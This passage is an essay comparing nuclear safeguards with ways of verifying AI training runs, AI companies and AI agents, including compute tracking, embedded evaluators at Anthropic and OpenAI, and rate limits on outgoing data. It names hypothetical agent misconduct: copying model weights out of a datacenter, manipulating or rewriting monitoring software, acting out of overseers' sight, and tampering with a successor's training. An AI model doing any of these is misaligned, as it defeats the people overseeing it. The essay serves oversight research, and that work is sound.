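Baker considers the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips to help verify their use. Baker argues that the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, if two conditions were met. Developers would first need secure and affordable ways to check the chips without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear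 systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

The argument does not cover what a model does after training, when an agent would be working out of its overseer's sight.

### Do AI systems leave lasting traces?

Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Obtaining them is also the hardest step in building a bomb, so tracking them is most of what a verification agency has to do.

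Computing hardware is the nearest equivalent for AI. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run is fairly visible because it takes chips, electricity and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. The finished model is much harder to track. A one-terabyte file can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds, and the copy works as well as the original. A thief who later wipes the disk properly leaves no trace comparable to the uranium dust that cleaners miss in a ventilation duct.

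Sceptics stress dual use, meaning that the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast AI chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. One cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

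Nuclear technology is dual-use, as AI is, and the IAEA manages to oversee it partly because inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Uranium enriched to 60% needs explaining wherever they find it. Inspectors could not infer an AI model's purpose from the amount of computation used to train it, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations might have produced either a tutor or a hacking tool.

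Daley proposes treating computing power as a warning sign that a large training run is under way, without claiming that it measures danger. Even this sign will become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model with abilities that once required 8 × 10²⁵. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, which involves no new training run to detect.

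Physics helps provide the traces that nuclear inspectors look for, but an AI agent's overseer has to set up ways to record what the agent does. Even a log kept by a separate program misses anything the agent does outside what that program monitors.

### Who can be held to a declaration?

States bind themselves by treaty, but an agency can do little when a state stops cooperating, as Iran's exclusion of inspectors shows. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments have also tended not to demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

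A company should be easier to hold to an agreement than a state, because courts can fine it, but it is unclear what the company should declare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. An inspector can check a nuclear operator's declaration of 48 kilograms by weighing the material, but has no comparable way to check a company's claim that its model is safe.

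Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to a nuclear declaration, in which developers would state specific safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. This would help with the wording of the claims, but nobody knows how to make the measurements that many of them would still need.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec assessed how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it would require countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could be ready. Earlier writers had often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" because of broad differences between the technologies or because it would be hard to enforce.

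| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Public collection of model releases, papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures about incidents, safety tests and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but could stop |
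| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all the hardware in a datacenter | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

The agency's database shows what the first of these would involve. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day, tagged by country and facility and ranked by predicted relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

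These ratings reflect how easy a tool would be to set up, and a tool can be easy to set up because it requires little of the companies. A public database would contain many of the companies' own announcements, but it could still reveal contradictions, such as shipping records showing more chips than a company had mentioned. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete, and recommends comparing public sources with voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the agency does. A hardware list would give inspectors something definite to count, but governments would first have to create the inspectorate.

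Unequal power is another objection to copying the nuclear model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised never to make any and accepted inspections. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. An AI agency could create a similar inequality if countries with a handful of datacenters did the reporting while the United States and China decided what counted as a violation. Neutral inspectors would help a little, because their findings are harder to dismiss as political. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases, compared with 4.9% of bilateral ones. But neutral inspectors would not fix unfair rules, so smaller countries would also need a say in the rules and a way to contest findings.

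None of this binds the AI itself. An agent can make a declaration, but it cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so its declaration is only another self-report.

### Trusted instruments and the secrets they collect

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would provide assurance, but they would also give inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley concludes that no instrument could have settled whether three or seven was right, because the choice depended on how much doubt each government was prepared to accept.

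The same conflict between verification and secrecy would arise in a datacenter. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how a company trains its best models, or how quickly a country could increase its computing power. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival can combine even brief compliance reports with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use.

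Daley thinks the problem reinforces itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying.

Baker is more hopeful, because states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But data from a training cluster might reveal part of the training method, whereas a rival cannot learn how to build a missile from the location of its base. Daley offers a more useful, technical reply, calling for channels that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected party check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. The network taps and mutually distrustful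 computers proposed for datacenters attempt to do this. Daley says researchers have so far measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is far from testing a whole system under attack by a state.

A company that suspects its own AI is in a much better position than the IAEA. It owns the building, the network and the keys, and it doesn't need to hide trade secrets from its own inspectors. It can keep the agent's log on a computer the agent cannot reach, without needing a treaty to permit it. It loses much of this advantage if it lets the agent write or maintain the monitoring software. Even with good instruments, an agent can manipulate what they measure, as the robot did when it diverted the water before it reached the meter.

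### Finding out before the damage

A state that takes nuclear fuel from a storage pool still needs months to process it, which gives inspectors time to notice. Training a large AI model also takes weeks or months, so an overseer who checks during the run could raise the alarm before it ends. Once training ends, little time remains to act. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

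Testing only the finished model can also be too late to protect the company itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders used to test models mainly just before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor's training. According to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

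Verification rules for AI may become outdated too quickly. Inspection procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 largely still work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban, and an AI treaty that took as long would regulate systems no longer in use.

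An agent can do harm within seconds, too fast for any inspection schedule, but the company can sometimes delay the harm. Suppose an agent tries to copy the one-terabyte model out of the datacenter. Capping outgoing data at 10 megabytes a second would increase the copying time from 80 seconds to about 28 hours, and someone might well notice in that time. Delaying large payments by a day also gives people time to notice. Neither measure helps when the harm is immediate, as when an agent deletes a record that has no backup.

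### Inspectors who move in

For 13 years, starting late in the Cold War, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked that no banned missiles left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The closest counterpart in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators on its premises. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's.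 The team's six members used the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The published terms of three of the arrangements differ quite a lot.

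| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay unpublished |

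*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

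In the pilot at four companies, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Redactions mattered more when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have a judgment from someone who saw the evidence, but they can't check it. The public is in much the same position with the IAEA, which also keeps what states tell it confidential.

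Several critics doubt that evaluators can be independent on these terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors come from a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

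Money is less of a problem for METR than for some other evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

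The right to publish and to disclose redactions protects a report's honesty but not the evaluators' access. A treaty gave American inspectors access to Votkinsk, and if the Soviet Union had expelled them, it could have expected to lose its own inspectors in Utah. By contrast, a company that ends an evaluation would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps invite regulation.

The scale also differs. Thirty people working for 13 years is 390 person-years, spent mostly on one question about one factory, while Apollo's team will spend two person-years on four broad questions. Recruiting more people would be expensive, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000–130,000 for international inspectors and $500,000–3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

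An evaluator in a company's office also gains less from being on site than an inspector at a factory gate. The inspector can look at a missile directly, while the evaluator mostly reads the company's data on its devices. Being there does let the evaluator ask for another experiment or talk to the engineers. At OpenAI, Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest.

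### Which tools also work on the AI?

Most tools modelled on nuclear safeguards monitor states and companies. Hardware lists, shipping records, chip locations and satellite images can help reveal a hidden datacenter, but they can't show that an agent is misusing its permitted access, because the misuse moves no chips and hardly changes total computing use.

The tools that constrain an agent are those that work whatever its motives, such as tamper-evident logs and random checks of results. A monitored cable with a limit on outgoing data, for example, slows the theft of a model whether a spy or the model itself started the transfer.

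Embedded evaluators can examine the AI more directly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is meant to find out whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have done it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Nuclear inspection has no equivalent to these questions. The answers will depend on monitoring and lie-detection methods that have serious weaknesses, but embedded evaluators can study versions of a model from different stages of training, which outsiders with access only to the released model cannot do.

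### Which premises survive

| Premise | State as suspect | Company as suspect | AI as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting traces | In part: hardware is visible, its use much less so | In part, for the same reason | In part: only where something records its actions |
| Binding declarations | In part: treaties bind, but enforcement is weak | In part: courts can fine it, but there are few precise claims to test | Fails |
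| Trusted instruments | In part: designs exist, but no one has proved them against a hostile state | In part: the company still controls most of the equipment | Holds while the AI cannot alter them |
| Detection before harm | In part: during long training runs | In part, for the same reason | Fails for fast, irreversible acts |
| Someone can go | Fails for now: no international AI inspectorate exists | In part: evaluators enter by invitation | In part: staff can look, but may not understand what they find |

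Only the premise about trusted instruments holds fully, and only when a company monitors its own AI. The premises about traces and visits hold in part, though no one can yet visit on behalf of a rival state. The other two hold in part for states and companies, but they fail for an AI that penalties do not deter and that can do harm within seconds. A company can therefore use sealed instruments and protected records to oversee its agents, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, but it cannot rely on the threat of exposure or on later inspection to stop them.
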